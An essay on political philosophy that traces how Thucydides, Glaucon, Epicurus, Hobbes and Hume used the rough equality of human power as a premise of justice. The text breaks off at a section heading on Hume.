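# Approximate Equality of Power as a Premise of Justice, from Hobbes to Hart and Rawls

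## What the equality premise says and what it is used to prove

Several theories of justice start from the claim that nobody is so much stronger than everyone else that he can safely ignore them. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume used this claim in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls used it in the twentieth, but they drew different conclusions from it. Rough equality of power might explain why a selfish person should keep the rules, or why law can work, or it might limit who has a claim to justice.

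The dispute over what follows from the premise is much older than Hobbes. A famous early treatment is in Thucydides's *History of the Peloponnesian War*, his account of the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BCE Athens sent thirty-eight ships and about 3,400 soldiers, allies included, against Melos, a small island that Spartans had settled and that had tried to stay neutral. Before attacking, the generals sent envoys, who refused to discuss whether Athens deserved its empire or whether Melos had wronged Athens. In the English version that Fordham University hosts, the envoys explain that "right, as the world goes, is only in question between equals in power". Hobbes, who published his own translation in 1629, has them say that people agree on justice only "when the necessity is equal", and a more recent translation, Thucydides's *Melian Dialogue*, has "the equality of power to compel".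 Hobbes's wording emphasizes the pressure each side feels to settle and the later wording emphasizes force, but they mean much the same thing, since the other side's force creates the pressure.

Athenian speakers had made the point more bluntly at Sparta before the war began, in a speech that Thucydides also reports. They said that those with the power to compel others have no need to go to law. They also complained that their subjects, used to dealing with them on equal terms, resented a small loss in court more than they would have resented open robbery.

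Since the Athenian envoys at Melos had ruled out talk of right, the Melians argued from interest. They said everyone benefits from keeping up a common protection under which people in danger can appeal to what is fair. Athens had as much at stake in this as anyone, because if it ever fell, others would follow its example in taking their revenge. The Athenians said they would run that risk. They added that sparing Melos would hurt them, since their subjects would take friendship with a weak island as a sign of weakness. The Melians then warned that an attack on one neutral would make enemies of all the rest, and the Athenians answered that they had little fear of the mainland states. Melos refused to submit, and after a siege the Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children into slavery and settled five hundred colonists on the island.

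### The premise itself

The equality premise is the claim that people are close enough in power that none can dominate the others for long. Power here means the ability to harm others, to resist harm from them, and to combine with allies. A surgeon and a farmhand differ in talent and income, yet either could injure the other and either could find friends to help. Wealth matters to the premise only where it turns into power, as when a rich man hires guards. The premise does not concern worth, since one can think all human beings equally valuable and also think that some are hopelessly outmatched, as the Melians had reason to think they were.

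The words "for long" matter too. The premise allows for a bully who wins on a given day, but not for a person who can keep everyone else down year after year, whatever they do.

A short Greek work by an unknown author, the *Anonymus Iamblichi*, shows how much this depends on people joining forces. It survives in parts that the later philosopher Iamblichus copied into a book of his own. According to Horky (2020), in *Anonymus Iamblichi, On Excellence (Peri Aretēs)*, most scholars date it to around 400 BCE, though two prefer the middle of the fourth century. In the translation by Wolfsdorf (2021), in *The Anonymus Iamblichi*, the author imagines a man whose flesh nothing can wound, who never falls ill, and who is as hard as adamant in body and soul. The author thinks even this man could not get away with taking more than his share, because the multitude would stand against him and beat him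 "either through skill or through force". He could keep his position only by putting his strength behind the law.

The author gives no argument that the multitude would win, and his claim depends on people opposing the man out of respect for law. Later in the same work he explains tyranny by the failure of this condition. A tyrant is flesh like anyone else, he says, and could take law and justice away from the many only if they had already abandoned both.

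The premise therefore has two versions. The pairwise version holds that any person could do serious harm to any other, and the adamantine man is a clear counterexample. The collective version requires only that, for any person, the others could form a confederacy (a combination that pools their strength) large enough to stop him, and could form it in time. The adamantine man does not refute this version if the author is right about the crowd. But the collective version makes the premise partly a claim about organisation, because people who cannot find or do not trust one another may not be anyone's equal in power, however many they are.

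### Three claims that people rest on it

Philosophers have used the premise to support three claims that are easy to run together.

The reason claim is that rough equality gives even the strongest a self-interested reason to accept rules of restraint. A farmer accepts this claim if he never moves his neighbours' boundary stones because any two neighbours could burn down his barn. But he rejects the other two claims if he also thinks it just as unjust to take land from a bedridden widow who could not retaliate, and believes that a god punishes land thieves too strong for any village to overpower.

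According to the scope claim, people owe duties of justice only to those who are roughly their equals in power. The Athenian envoys assumed this. A nobleman who fights duels might also hold it, if he thinks he owes fair dealing only to men who could meet him with a sword. He need not think fair dealing benefits him, since he has often lost by it and does it for honour. Nor does he think the rules need superior force to maintain them, since he has known swordsmen nobody could beat who obeyed them out of shame.

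The enforcement claim, which concerns institutions, is that a community can enforce rules only where its law-keepers together outmatch any offender. A magistrate with four constables knows she cannot collect a fine from a landowner who keeps forty armed men. She is also sure that the landowner wrongs his tenants when he robs them. But she doubts that equal strength gives anybody much reason for restraint, because she has watched two evenly matched families fight for a generation when neither dared to stop first.

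The step to watch is the one from reason to scope. If the reason claim is true, rough equality is *enough* to give the strong a motive for forbearance, that is, for refraining from harming or taking when they could. The scope claim makes equality *necessary* for duty, and nothing about necessity follows from the reason claim alone. To get there one needs two further premises:

1. People owe a duty of justice only where they stand to gain by accepting it.
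2. Nothing except rough equality makes forbearance pay.

The Melians attacked premise 2. They admitted that they were weaker but argued that Athens would still gain by restraint, because fortunes change and an attack would alarm neutral states. The Athenians disputed how large those gains were but did not deny that such gains could count, so the strength of their case against sparing Melos depended on how accurately they had estimated the risks.

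Premise 1 belongs to mutual advantage theory, which holds that just rules are those that leave each party better off than it would be without them. The farmer with the bedridden neighbour rejects this premise, as does anyone who thinks the killing at Melos was unjust whether or not it served Athens.

### Justice as a pact: Glaucon and Epicurus

The two best-known ancient accounts of justice as a bargain both start from vulnerable people, but they draw its boundary in different places.

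In *Republic*, Plato has his brother Glaucon present the first of them. People begin in what later writers call a state of nature, a condition without government or agreed rules. Doing wrong benefits the wrongdoer, but suffering wrong does more harm than doing it does good. Once people have experienced both, those who cannot do wrong without also suffering it agree neither to do wrong nor to suffer it. Justice is therefore a compromise between the best outcome, doing wrong with impunity, and the worst, suffering it with no power of revenge. Anyone who could do wrong without suffering it would be mad to join the pact.

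Some arithmetic shows where the argument depends on equality. Suppose a person gains 1 from each wrong he commits and loses 3 from each wrong he suffers. If he commits *m* wrongs and suffers *n*, life without the pact is worth *m* − 3*n* to him, and life under the pact is worth 0. He does better under the pact whenever 3*n* is greater than *m*. Someone who wrongs others as often as they wrong him therefore gains a good deal from the pact, and so does someone who wrongs them twice as often. *Rough* equality is enough, and the worse it is to be a victim, the more unequal people can be and still all benefit. But for someone whom nobody can harm, *n* is zero, so he only loses by joining the pact.

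Glaucon then tells the story of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the kingdom. Glaucon says a just man with such a ring would behave no better. The ring brings *n* close to zero without making the shepherd stronger, because nobody can resist or punish a man they cannot see. Secrecy can therefore upset the balance as thoroughly as strength can. Rachel Barney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus*, points out that Glaucon, unlike Plato's other two critics of justice, does not rely on a division of people into strong and weak. On his account everyone is party to the pact and everyone would cheat if they could. Glaucon also says that he does not believe this argument. He wants Socrates to refute it, and much of the *Republic* is Plato's attempt to do so.

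Glaucon's speech is the model for what *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls 1958) describes as a pact between rational egoists whose stability depends on a balance of power.

Epicurus, who founded a school in Athens about a century after the events at Melos, accepted much of this picture himself. He writes in *Principal Doctrines, 31* that natural justice is a pact for mutual benefit, neither to harm nor to suffer harm. Asmis (2024), in *The Social Contract in Epicureanism*, reads the key Greek word, *symbolon*, as "token" or "guarantee", so that justice is the agreement that secures the benefit and not the benefit itself. On her reading of the doctrines that follow, justice exists only in such agreements, which people make at particular times and places, and a law stops being just when it stops being useful to the community. Philosophers now use "circumstances of justice" for the conditions under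 which rules of justice are possible and useful. The standard examples are moderate scarcity and limited generosity, because people who had plenty of everything, or who cared for strangers as they do for themselves, would not need a pact against taking from one another. One way to put the dispute over the scope claim is to ask whether rough equality of power is also one of these circumstances.

Epicurus also had an answer to the ring. He held that injustice is bad because of the fear of discovery, not in itself. A man who breaks the pact in secret can never be confident of escaping, even if he has escaped a thousand times. Asmis reports that ancient critics thought Epicurus greatly exaggerated this fear. She defends him by saying that he was weighing one gain against a whole life of worry. That is a fair point, but it does not cover a man who could rely on his ring, because he would have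 nothing to worry about.

Epicurus writes in *Principal Doctrines, 32* that there was neither justice nor injustice with animals that could not make agreements about harm, or with tribes that could not or would not make them. This restriction resembles the scope claim but differs from it, because the animals are excluded by their inability to agree.

Hermarchus, who led the school after Epicurus, made the point explicit in an argument that survives only because Porphyry quoted it in *On abstinence from animal food* while trying to refute the case for eating meat. Hermarchus argued that animals have no reason and so cannot share in law. If people could make a compact with animals under which neither side killed the other, he thought, it would be good to extend justice to them for the security this would bring. Since no such compact is possible, people can get that security only by remaining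 free to kill animals. This argument places lions and wolves outside justice along with sheep and oxen, because it excludes animals for their lack of reason, whatever their strength.

Human beings too weak to threaten anyone are a harder case for a theory of this kind. The Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, wrote that in the earliest compacts neighbours agreed not to harm each other and to take pity on each other's women and small children. The children have nothing to bargain with, but they get protection because people who can bargain ask for it on their behalf.

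It remains unclear to whom the neighbours owe the duty to leave the child alone. A being has moral standing if others owe it duties for its own sake, whatever it can give or threaten. If a child has moral standing, a neighbour who hurts her wrongs *her*. On a strict mutual advantage theory, he wrongs the father with whom he made the bargain. The difference usually matters little, since he should leave the child alone either way, but it matters if the father dies and no relative takes his place. If she had moral standing before, she would still have it. On the mutual advantage theory, she would be protected only as long as someone with something to offer still wanted her to be.

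## Hobbes: equality as shared vulnerability

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) wrote his political philosophy in the 1640s and early 1650s, during the English Civil War and its aftermath. Like Glaucon and Epicurus, he treats justice as an agreement among people who can hurt one another. He adds an argument that practically any adult can kill any other, and he explains how this first makes people fight and then gives them a reason to stop.

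### From equality to war

Chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651) describes how people would live without a government. Hobbes admits at once that some are stronger or quicker than others. He thinks the differences are too small to rely on, because the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, "either by secret machination, or by confederacy with others". Secret killing supports the pairwise version of the equality premise, since a servant with poison needs no help. Confederacy supports the collective version. The allies are people in the same danger, so anyone strong enough to threaten all his neighbours gives them all a reason to combine. The *Anonymus Iamblichi* had relied on the crowd's respect for law to stop its adamantine man, whereas Hobbes relies on the crowd's fear.

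Hobbes's earlier version of the argument, in *De Cive* (first published in Latin in 1642), does not depend on allies. He starts from the fragility of the human body. When it perishes, a man's strength and wisdom perish with it, and even the weakest can easily kill the strongest. He reasons that people who can do equal things to each other are equals, and that killing is the greatest thing one person can do to another, so all adults are equal by nature.

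This test considers only whether a person can kill, however unlikely he is to succeed. Seventeenth-century critics mocked it. Kinch Hoekstra, in a chapter of Lloyd's collection *Hobbes Today* (2013), quotes James Tyrrell, who recalled the story that Pope Adrian IV choked on a fly in his drink. If the fly had meant to do it, Tyrrell wrote, Hobbes would have to call it the pope's equal. William Lucy thought the appeal to confederacy was no better, since enough flies together could do anything.

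Hobbes claims that people are even more equal in mind than in body, but only after setting aside eloquence and science, which few people have. That leaves prudence, which he takes to be experience, and people who attend equally to the same things for the same time gain equal experience of them. He says readers who find this incredible are probably vain, since almost everyone thinks himself wiser than most people. He then treats this vanity as proof of equality, because he thinks the best sign of an equal distribution is that every man is content with his share.

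Hobbes's joke is a good one, but it fails as an argument. Hoekstra points out that if many people think themselves unusually attractive, they are not therefore equally good-looking. Still, the joke contains a point Hobbes needs later, that hardly anyone will accept a low place in somebody else's ranking.

Hobbes then argues that equality of ability produces equality of hope. When neither of two men is plainly outmatched, each can expect to get what he wants, and if they want the same thing and cannot share it, they become enemies. They also come to fear and distrust each other, which Hobbes calls "diffidence". Anyone who plants a field or builds a good house must expect others to join forces to take it, and perhaps his life as well. Those who take it then face the same danger from others.

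The most reasonable protection is to strike first, which Hobbes calls "anticipation." A man tries to master as many others as he can, by force or trickery, until he sees no power left that could endanger him. Someone who cares only about safety would do this, and he has more reason to because some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. People who would be content within modest bounds cannot survive long by defence alone while such conquerors grow stronger, so they must expand too. One peaceful farmer may therefore attack another because neither can be sure of the other.

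People also fight for reputation, over "a word, a smile, a different opinion", since each wants others to value him as highly as he values himself. Hobbes calls the whole condition war even on days when nobody is fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than one or two showers. Nobody farms, builds or trades when he cannot expect to keep the results. Hobbes reminds readers who doubt this picture of human nature that they lock their chests at home, against their own children and servants, even though their country has laws and armed officers.

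Hobbes did not believe that this war had ever covered the whole world, but he thought that kings live in it permanently, with forts on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. Kings suffer less from it because their defences protect their subjects' work, whereas a man on his own has nobody to keep watch while he sleeps.

### How the same equality recommends peace

So far equality has only done harm, but it also gives people a reason to make peace, because nobody can win for good. In *De Cive* Hobbes says that the war is perpetual by its nature, since victory cannot end a fight between equals. He adds that even the strongest conqueror faces so much danger that it would be a miracle if he died of old age.

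Hoekstra gives an example that shows how little equality Hobbes's argument requires. Suppose a man named Alpha has a nine in ten chance of surviving any fight, while each of his ordinary opponents has a one in ten chance of surviving a fight with him. Alpha's chance of living through *n* fights is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.48 after seven fights and 0.04 after thirty, so at one fight a day he will probably be dead within about a week. Alpha is far stronger than his opponents, yet he too would do much better under a peace that ended the fighting, just as the parties to Glaucon's bargain do better by agreeing not to wrong one another.

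The example assumes that Alpha's odds stay the same. Hobbes gives a reason to doubt this in a passage Hoekstra quotes, where he remarks that a reputation for power is itself power, because it attracts people who need protection. Each victory might bring Alpha so many followers that his risk in the next fight falls to a tenth of what it was, from 10 per cent to 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and so on. His chance of surviving every fight would then be about 89 per cent, however many there were. So Hobbes's argument applies to the strongest person only if winning does not make the next win much easier.

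Everyone else has strong reasons to seek peace. Hobbes says that fear of death, desire for a comfortable life and the hope of earning one by work incline people to it. They can then work out terms of peace, which he calls laws of nature. He defines a law of nature as a general rule, discovered by reason, that forbids a person to do what destroys his own life. In the natural condition each person also has a *right* of nature, a liberty to do whatever he judges will preserve him. Since anything might turn out to be useful against an enemy, this amounts to a right to everything, "even to one anothers body". While people keep that right, nobody is safe, however strong or wise he is.

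The first law of nature is therefore to seek peace wherever there is hope of getting it. The second is to give up the right to everything, if others will do so too, and to be content with as much liberty against them as one would allow them against oneself. Hobbes's form of the reason claim is that people have reason to give up this right only if others do the same, because a man who disarms alone makes himself prey.

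But equality does not make anyone keep the agreement, and in one way it makes agreement harder. When two people promise to do something for each other later, whoever goes first has no assurance that the other will follow. Hobbes says that in the natural condition any reasonable suspicion voids such a covenant (his word for an agreement that leaves someone to perform later). Nothing there could compel performance, since all are equal and each judges for himself whether his fears are justified. A few chapters later he writes that "covenants without the sword are but words". This is the enforcement claim, which H. L. A. Hart restated three centuries later as a condition of workable law.

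### The ninth law of nature

People who want peace must decide what terms to offer those who seem weaker or more foolish than themselves. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes rejects Aristotle's view that some people are by nature fit to command and others to serve. He argues that very few people are foolish enough to prefer being governed by others, and that those who think themselves wise seldom win when they fight those who do not.

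Hobbes then argues that people must acknowledge equality whether or not nature has made them equal. Even if they are unequal, they will think themselves equal and make peace only on equal terms, and so "such equalitie must be admitted". The ninth law therefore requires everyone to acknowledge others as his equals by nature, and Hobbes calls the breach of it pride. The tenth law, which follows from the ninth, forbids anyone making peace to keep a right that he would not let everyone else keep. Hobbes says that people need to keep some rights to live, such as control of their own bodies and the use of air, water and roads.

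*De Cive* gives the same rule, but its only reason is that unequal people are likely to fight over who will govern. *Leviathan* adds that they would fight because they think themselves equal or superior, as the joke about wisdom suggested.

The argument is unusual because it derives equal treatment from the possibility that people are not equal. It still relies on power, since a person who refuses unequal terms must be able to make trouble by refusing. The Melians could not make enough trouble to deter Athens. If the weak could do nothing to the strong, they might feel just as insulted by unequal terms, but Hobbes would have given the strong no reason to care.

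### Is the equality a fact, a belief or a rule?

Readers disagree about what kind of claim Hobbes is making about equality. On a familiar reading, he states a fact about human beings and builds his theory on it. Hoekstra quotes two examples of this reading. Leo Strauss wrote in a 1936 book that a new philosophy becomes possible once someone raises the equality of all men to a principle. Bernard Baumrin went further, saying that modern moral and political theory begins with Hobbes and springs from his theory of equality.

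Hoekstra thinks they have misplaced the equality. Hobbes divides human nature into bodily strength, experience, reason and passion, and Hoekstra finds passages where he says that people differ by nature in each of them. Hobbes says, for instance, that old people are more prudent than young ones, and that people with quick imaginations gain more experience in the same time. François Peleau, a young Frenchman who corresponded with Hobbes, made a similar objection to him in 1656, mentioning the ill, the insane and the extremely timid.

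Each person's strengths and weaknesses need not balance out. In 1672 John Eachard mocked the idea that they do by supposing that Roger has huge legs but Dick has the quicker eye. Hoekstra answers that Roger may just as well have both. Alliances need not make people equal in power either, because, as Tyrrell observed, the strong can ally with others as strong as themselves.

On Hoekstra's own reading, equality is mainly something that people must grant one another. He points to *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes's first account of the natural condition, where Hobbes observes how easily the weaker can destroy the stronger and concludes that people "ought to admit amongst themselves equality". This is advice rather than a factual claim. A person can admit or acknowledge equality in this sense without believing in it. Hobbes's Latin verb is *agnoscere*, which Roman lawyers also used when a man accepted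 someone as his son, by birth or by adoption. Hoekstra compares telling someone that he is your equal to telling him that it was nice to meet him, a remark that can keep the peace without anyone checking whether it is true.

This reading explains the ninth law very well, but it explains the derivation of war less well. Hoekstra says that equal confidence starts the fighting, because people act as if they were equals whatever their real strength. That seems right about how fights start, but Hobbes also needs to explain why no victory ends them. False confidence does not explain this, since defeat would soon correct it. In *De Cive* he says that the fighting continues because the fighters are equal.

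S. A. Lloyd offers another explanation in a book that Hoekstra cites. Hobbes wants to describe a condition in which nobody owes obedience to anybody, so he has to suppose that people are roughly equal in the qualities that let some dominate others. Otherwise natural rulers would emerge. On this view, equality is partly a condition of the thought experiment. That would explain why Hobbes states it so flatly despite knowing about infants and invalids, but it leaves open how well the thought experiment fits the world.

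Hoekstra himself keeps a factual premise, though a weaker one than equality. He grants that the argument works only if everyone is vulnerable to being killed by others, and only if no natural inequality is overwhelming, widespread and obvious. I think this is right, but the vulnerability also has to last, as the arithmetic about Alpha shows.

If Hoekstra's history is right, Strauss and Baumrin were also wrong to treat natural equality as new. The Roman jurist Ulpian had stated it, Pope Gregory the Great had repeated it, and Robert Filmer was attacking it as a common opinion by about 1630. These writers were mostly discussing freedom and the right to rule, and many who believed in natural equality accepted slavery anyway. But an old idea can still be the foundation of a theory, so the history does not settle the dispute over how Hobbes uses natural equality.

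### The Foole

Hobbes's third law of nature says that people must perform their covenants, and he defines injustice as not performing them. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, a character he calls the Foole objects by asking why a selfish person should keep an agreement once it is made. Hobbes names him after the fool in the Psalms who says in his heart that there is no God.

The Foole accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them may be called injustice. He asks whether breaking one might still be reasonable when it benefits the person who breaks it, especially if the gain would let him ignore "the power of other men". Hobbes's example is an heir who kills his father to get the crown. The objection is sharp because a single successful injustice might free someone from the vulnerability to others that made justice advantageous.

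Hobbes limits the question to bargains where one party has already performed or where some power will enforce the agreement. He excludes promises where neither side has any security, since he does not count those as valid covenants. He also says that we should judge an action by what a person could foresee, so a man who does something that tends to his own destruction acts foolishly even if luck saves him.

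Hobbes's main reply is that in a condition of war, nobody can hope to defend himself by his own strength or wit without allies. A man who declares it reasonable to deceive those who help him can expect no safety beyond what his own power provides. A group would accept or keep him only by mistake, and he cannot reasonably plan his life around other people's mistakes. If the group casts him out, he perishes. Hobbes also thinks that an attempt to seize a crown will probably fail, and that anyone who succeeds teaches others to do the same to him.

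Hobbes's reply is easier to assess as an expected-value calculation. Let *g* be what a man gains by breaking a covenant undetected, ℓ what he loses if his allies find out, and *p* the chance that they do. The expected value of breaking it is (1 − *p*)*g* − *p*ℓ. If the gain is 1 and the loss is 99, this is positive only when the chance of discovery is below one in a hundred. Hobbes in effect says that ℓ is enormous, since it includes the man's life, and that nobody can be confident that *p* is tiny.

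Each part of this argument is open to objection. Hobbes speaks of a man who *declares* that he may deceive his helpers, which someone who cheats in secret does not do. Someone with the ring of Gyges could keep *p* close to zero, and Hobbes has no better answer to him than Epicurus had.

A gang is a harder case, because its members might keep their promises to one another and break every promise they make to a weak outsider whose help they will never need. Hobbes argues elsewhere that covenants with heretics and habitual promise-breakers are binding. But he reasons that any fault serious enough to release us from a covenant should have stopped us from making it, which does not show that the gang loses anything by cheating an outsider.

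The size of ℓ depends on how much a man needs allies. For someone who could defend himself alone, it would be close to zero, and breaking a covenant would be in his interest whenever he had something to gain by it. Hobbes does not discuss such a man here, having just said that no man can hope to defend himself alone. His answer to the Foole therefore depends on that claim about human weakness.

### Irresistible power

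Hobbes does discuss someone who needs no allies, namely God. In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, he asks what gives God the right to rule people and to make them suffer. He derives this right from God's irresistible power, rather than from any obedience we owe God out of gratitude for making us.

The reasoning uses the same premises as the argument for peace. By nature everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. Human beings give that right up because none of them could enforce it, and trying would put them all in danger. But a man whose power nobody could resist would have had no reason to give it up. He could have ruled and defended both himself and the others "according to his own discretion". God has such power, so he keeps the right that everyone else had to give up.

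Hobbes reads God's answer to Job as an argument from power alone. Job's friends infer from his suffering that he must have sinned, and Job insists that he is innocent. God agrees that Job is innocent, but justifies the suffering by asking Job where he was when God laid the foundations of the earth.

Hobbes's conclusion is milder and stranger than the usual claim that might makes right, because by a right he means only a liberty, the absence of an obligation to refrain. An irresistible ruler can do no injustice, since injustice is the breaking of a covenant and he has made none. Hobbes is not saying that the ruler's victims deserve their treatment or ought to be pleased with it. He also presents the irresistible man as a counterfactual, though the prospect of very powerful AI has since led some people to take the idea more seriously.

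In *De Cive*, Hobbes applies the same reasoning to ordinary people who happen to be stronger than others. A healthy man may compel a sick one, or an adult a child, to give some guarantee of future obedience, because it would be absurd to let a weak enemy go and wait for him to become strong. The stronger party's advantage is only temporary, and he has reason to use it because he expects to lose it. Someone who accepted this argument would be most inclined to restrain the weak when he expected them to catch up.

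None of this commits Hobbes to the scope claim in its simple form. He says that a weaker prince who makes a bad peace with a stronger one out of fear must keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises. He states this rule for the weaker party, but his definition of injustice makes no exception for stronger ones. Duties of justice can therefore hold between unequals who have made an agreement, though overwhelming power removes the stronger side's motive for making one.

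### Beasts, captives and the limits of covenant

Hobbes excludes animals from justice for a different reason. Like Hermarchus, he says that nobody can make a covenant with them, because they do not understand speech and so cannot accept or give up a right.

He then says something similar about God. People cannot covenant with God except through revelation or through those who govern in his name, because otherwise they cannot know whether he has accepted. Agreement therefore fails with a being much weaker than us and with one infinitely stronger, and in both cases Hobbes's reason is the lack of known acceptance. This reason would not exclude a very powerful being that could talk to us plainly. Such a being could make a covenant, though it might see no point in it.

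A human conqueror usually sees a reason to seek a promise from the people he defeats. In the chapter of *Leviathan* called *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, Hobbes says that victory alone gives no right of dominion over the defeated. A captive in chains or in prison has no obligation, so he may justly break out, kill his master or carry him off as a captive. He becomes obligated only when he promises not to run away or use violence, and the victor trusts him enough to give him his bodily freedom.

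This is consistent with the claim that a conqueror may by right compel the conquered, because a right is only a liberty. Neither the conqueror who keeps a captive in chains nor the captive who kills him does wrong. To put the captive under an obligation, the conqueror needs his promise, and Hobbes holds that a promise made out of fear is binding. Hobbes does not say why a victor would want the promise, but presumably it is because a man in chains needs a guard and does little work, and the victor is vulnerable while he sleeps.

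Hoekstra argues that for Hobbes, peace generally comes about when fighting produces inequalities, the stronger consolidate their hold over the weaker, and the weaker submit. Equals cannot end their war in this way, so they have to create a superior by agreement.

### The sovereign as a deliberate inequality

The superior they create is the sovereign, a person or an assembly with enough force to punish anyone. Hobbes says in chapter 15 that the punishment must be greater than the benefit people expect from breaking their covenants, which changes the Foole's calculation for everyone under the law. The threat of punishment also helps people who could never have defended themselves, because the state can punish a thief who robs an orphan even if the orphan has no friends.

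Even so, the orphan's own claim remains weak. Hobbes distinguishes damage from injury, and holds that a person can injure only someone with whom he has a covenant. He says that private people may forgive one another's debts but not robberies, because robbery and violence are injuries to the commonwealth. In *De Cive* he says that a man who harms a fellow citizen with whom he has made no contract damages him, but injures only whoever holds the power of government. Hobbes gives the orphan more reliable protection than Lucretius's neighbours gave their children, but no more moral standing, since on his account a thief who robs her does not wrong her.

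In chapter 21, Hobbes says that nothing a sovereign does to a subject can be an injustice, because every subject is the author of everything the sovereign does. A sovereign may even put a subject to death without either wronging the other. The sovereign is still subject to God and so has to observe the laws of nature, which include equity and mercy, but his subjects cannot hold him to them.

Subjects can still make the sovereign's life dangerous. Hobbes lists what he calls natural punishments, the harms that follow from breaking the laws of nature as disease follows from intemperance. Negligent government leads to rebellion, he says, and rebellion to slaughter. Subjects also keep the right to resist anyone who comes to kill them, because nobody can give up that right. Hobbes observes that this is why armed men escort criminals to execution, even though the criminals have consented to the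 law that condemns them.

The sovereign is physically vulnerable too. Hoekstra notes that a king's footman may poison him or his chambermaid stab him in his sleep. According to Lloyd's introduction to the same collection, Arash Abizadeh argues that Hobbes knew no ruler could have enough force to keep order by force alone. The state has to cultivate an image of nearly unlimited power, which is partly an illusion, and subjects obey partly because they fear what would follow if it collapsed. Such a sovereign needs soldiers who will obey and subjects who will pay for them, so he has a selfish reason to govern tolerably well. If he didn't need them, only his duty to God would restrain him.

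## Hume: justice as a useful convention among those who can resist

The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) agreed with Hobbes that people invented justice because it served their interests, but he worried less about murder than about theft. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he observes that nobody can take away a person's peace of mind, and that someone who injures another's body gains nothing from what he destroys. Possessions are different, because a thief can carry them off undamaged and there are never enough to satisfy everyone. Hobbes would have replied that killing a rival does bring a gain, because a dead rival can no longer attack. Hume's focus on theft still shapes his theory, since his rules of justice are mainly rules about property.

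### A convention about possessions

Hume thinks people need such rules because they are weak on their own. A lion has great appetites and the strength to satisfy them, and a sheep is weak but wants little, whereas a human being wants a great deal and has few natural means of getting it. People make up for this by joining their strength, dividing their work and helping one another through bad luck. Theft threatens this cooperation, and so does ordinary generosity, because most people are generous mainly to family and friends, and a man may rob a stranger to feed his children.

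The remedy is a convention under which each person leaves other people's possessions alone provided they do the same for him. It requires no promises, and Hume compares it to two men who row a boat together without having made any. A single just act may do harm, as when someone returns a great fortune to a miser, but Hume thinks everyone gains from the system as a whole because society would collapse without it.

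Hume argues that people set up the rules of justice out of self-interest, but think it *wrong* to break them because of sympathy, the tendency to pick up other people's feelings. When someone cheats a stranger, people share the stranger's distress even if the cheat hasn't harmed them, and they come to disapprove of cheating in general, including their own.

### Changing one condition at a time

Hume returned to the subject in 1751 with a bolder claim. In *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he argues that public usefulness is the *only* origin of justice. Everyone grants that justice is useful, so he has to show that nothing else supports it. He imagines a change that would make rules of property useless and asks whether anyone would still have a duty to follow them.

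Hume begins with a world where nature supplies everything people could want. Nobody there would divide up goods, he says, because anyone who lost something could reach for another just as good. People already treat air this way, and land too in fertile countries with few inhabitants. He then restores scarcity but imagines people who care as much for everyone else as for themselves. They would have no use for promises or boundary stones. Families come close to this, and he notes that new religious movements have often tried to hold their goods in common, until their members' selfishness returned.

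The opposite extremes have the same effect. After a shipwreck, Hume says, it is no crime to grab whatever will save you, whoever owned it before, and starving people in a besieged city need not die out of respect for property. Governments open private granaries without the owners' consent even in much milder shortages. Finally, he imagines a virtuous man among ruffians who care nothing for fairness or the future. This man may seize any sword or shield he can find, because his respect for justice no longer makes him or anyone else safer.

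Hume concludes that justice arises from the middling condition in which people usually live. They favour themselves and their friends but can learn the advantages of fair dealing, and nature gives them a good deal if they work but little otherwise. Rawls later adopted this account of the circumstances of justice.

The experiments work well for property but less well for violence, since a man in the land of plenty could still break his neighbour's arm. When Hume says there could be no injury in such a place, he is thinking only of goods.

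### Creatures who cannot make their resentment felt

Later in the section, in paragraph 3.18, Hume imagines a rational species that lives among human beings but is so weak in body and mind that its members could offer no resistance. However badly people provoked them, they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment".

Hume thinks that people would owe these creatures no justice. The creatures could have no rights or property that their masters had to respect, and would keep their belongings only as long as the masters allowed. Nor would they and the masters form a society, which "supposes a degree of equality". The masters would only command, and the creatures would only obey. The laws of humanity, which rest on compassion and confer no rights, would still bind the masters to treat the creatures gently.

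Hermarchus had excluded animals from justice because they lack reason. Hume's creatures have reason, so he excludes them only because they are weak. They also resent their treatment, as a wronged person would, but their resentment has no consequences for anyone else.

This is a form of the scope claim that excludes very few people, because Hume applies it to creatures incapable of "all resistance", even under the highest provocation. The Melians were much weaker than Athens but held out through a siege, so by this test Athens owed them justice. A servant who could burn down his master's barn would also be owed justice. The creatures' weakness matters only in their dealings with human beings. Hume's argument allows them to have property among themselves, since they are rational and may be evenly matched with one another, though any human who wanted their goods could take them.

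Hobbes thought that a man with irresistible power would have had a right to rule everyone else as he saw fit. The masters in Hume's example have the same power over the creatures but no such right, because cruelty to them would be wrong. The creatures have moral standing in one sense, since compassion is concern for them. But they have no right to gentle treatment, so they cannot demand it.

### Whether the condition was new

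Annette Baier, in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), argues that Hume added this condition when he wrote the *Enquiry*. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (2015), thinks it was already implicit in the *Treatise*.

The wording of the *Treatise* supports Baier. Hume says there that justice comes "only" from selfishness and limited generosity together with scarcity, and he sets no limit on how unequal people may be. When he does mention superior strength, he is describing parents, who use it to govern their children but are restrained by affection. This somewhat resembles his later picture of masters and creatures, except that there compassion, rather than love, restrains the stronger.

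But the argument of the *Treatise* requires more than Hume spells out, and Zagorac has a point here. Each person leaves others' goods alone on condition that they leave his alone, and someone whose goods nobody could take would gain nothing from that condition. Hume assumes hardly anyone is like this. He says practically everyone has reason to fear other people's greed, and that life outside society is worse than the worst life within it.

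These assumptions still fall short of rough equality. A slave-owner also needs other people's work, but he gets it by giving orders and need not let them own anything. The convention would benefit him only if the others could withhold their help or take something back, which the creatures in the *Enquiry* cannot do.

### Useless to whom?

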